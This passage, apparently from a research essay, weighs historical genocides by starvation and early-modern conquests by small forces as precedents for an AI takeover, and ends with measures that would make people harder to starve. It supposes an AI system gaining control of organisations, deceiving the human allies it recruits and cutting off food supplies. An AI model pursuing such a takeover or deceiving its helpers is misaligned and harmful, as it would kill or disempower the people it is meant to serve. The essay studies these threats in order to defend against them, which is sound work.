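The perpetrators also began with a state or an army. Talat could send a telegram and expect policemen, railwaymen and clerks to act on it. An AI system would have to build such an organisation, take one over or persuade people to hand it one. The last seems the most likely, since governments and companies are already giving AI systems more to do. But an official who puts an AI system in charge of ordering grain does not also give it command of soldiers to guard the grain.

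Finally, some people survived in every case. This is good evidence that hunger and thirst seldom kill everyone, even when the perpetrators want them to. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after an AI takeover, since many victims survived only because their persecutors changed policy or lost power. Trotha's order lasted two months, and the Khmer Rouge ruled for less than four years.

In the next few years, the case against the comparison is stronger, because an AI system would still need people to run its power stations and repair its robots. That case will weaken if robots take over this work, and if people come to rely on AI systems for food without keeping any other way to get it.

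### Conquests by small forces

Other historical cases might suggest that a small force can conquer without a state behind it. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and two years later helped destroy the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized major ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo thinks that somewhat better technology and more skill in strategy and diplomacy were enough, and that an AI system might therefore be able to take over the world without being vastly superior to everyone else.

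Matthew Barnett and others objected that smallpox and other diseases were responsible for much of the conquest of the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease, and that even if disease had killed nine-tenths of the Aztecs and Incas, the rest would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses far more than nine-tenths of its strength, because nobody is left to organise it. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books.

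The objection about local allies is harder to answer. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Spanish conquest of Mexico would have been impossible without local allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who provided tens of thousands of warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the country. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall also rejects the idea that a few Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors for the final assault, so about 99 per cent of his army was local. Allies were also crucial to Afonso.

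Kokotajlo doesn't deny any of this. He gives diplomacy much of the credit and suggests that an AI system might also win by advising one group of people in a war against another. His cases show that a small group can end up ruling a large population, but not that it can do so with little manpower, because the conquerors borrowed most of theirs.

The Tlaxcaltecs joined Cortés because they expected to be better off without the Aztecs, and they kept some autonomy under Spain for the rest of the sixteenth century. An AI system that meant to starve everyone would have nothing comparable to offer its helpers, so it would have to deceive them. Such deception is possible, since the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies, but the helpers would have a strong reason to change sides once they began to go hungry.

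### Mass death, loss of power and extinction

Karnofsky defines defeat by AI as people being "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". The genocides are more relevant to some of these fates than to others.

The three genocides are most informative about mass death. The table applies their death rates to a world of 8 billion people. It illustrates scale and is not a forecast, because no perpetrator could treat the whole world as Trotha treated the Herero.

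| Death rate | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, median estimate (21%) | 1.7 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Armenians, highest estimate (69%) | 5.5 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Herero, highest estimate (81%) | 6.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

Even the highest of these rates would leave more people alive than there were in 1850. Nothing in the three genocides suggests that deprivation could kill all of these survivors while they still had land to live on. An AI industry that made the whole planet uninhabitable might kill them all, but that would be a different process with no historical precedent.

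People could lose power to AI without anyone dying. Bales distinguishes three forms of this loss. In "domination", AI systems have illegitimate power over what people do. In "incapacitation", people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, for instance because they cannot get food and shelter. In "disenfranchisement", humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation, though people could still eat well. Incapacitation comes closest to the position of the Cambodian villagers, who could not keep a garden or leave.

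Bales thinks the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems with extreme power, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative. But the order of events in the genocides is a reason to worry about milder losses of power. The Armenians lost their weapons, leaders and property before their food. If people could no longer change how AI systems supplied them, they might not starve, but they would depend on the systems continuing to feed them.

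### What would make people harder to starve

Stored food gives people time to repair a failure or find another supplier, but only if they can get to it. The people of Harput had grain at home but starved because the government marched them away from it. In Deir ez-Zor, the state kept its grain for the army while deportees died nearby. Stores protect people best when they are close to home and have many owners, so that no single authority can lock them all.

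Local production helps for longer. Cambodians could grow vegetables and catch fish again after the Khmer Rouge fell, and most of them survived 1979, although perhaps hundreds of thousands did not. They needed land, seed and tools, and permission to use them. Local food is safest as an addition to trade, because a region that relied only on its own harvest would be in danger whenever that harvest failed, as it did around Deir ez-Zor in 1916.

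Relief works best when the people providing it are already in place. The Armenian council in Aleppo could quickly send money to Deir ez-Zor because Armenian Catholics already had offices in both towns. The Ottoman government and the Khmer Rouge both kept foreigners away from the people who were starving. Relief organisations need legal protection against such bans, and ways to communicate and move supplies that do not depend on the system that has failed.

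When control is dispersed, no single decision can cut off everyone. The Khmer Rouge abolished money, markets and home cooking, so a village whose officials had sent away its rice had nowhere else to get food. Having several suppliers would not be enough if they all used the same AI model, because institutions that share a model may fail together, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn. Local control does not guarantee kindness either, since the villagers of Hasançelebi robbed the convoys with little prompting.

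People also need to be able to refuse. In the genocides, refusal saved the most lives when the person refusing had real authority. Estorff could move the prisoners off Shark Island because he commanded the army there. Tahsin objected to killing the Armenians of Erzurum, but his superiors overruled him. Sienicki and Sienicki write that people need practical ways to challenge an AI system's decisions and change its role, though they do not have to approve its every action. That may become harder in armies. Bidochko writes that large robot fleets will need software that lets one person supervise several machines. Such software would keep more soldiers out of danger, but fewer people would have to agree before the machines could act.
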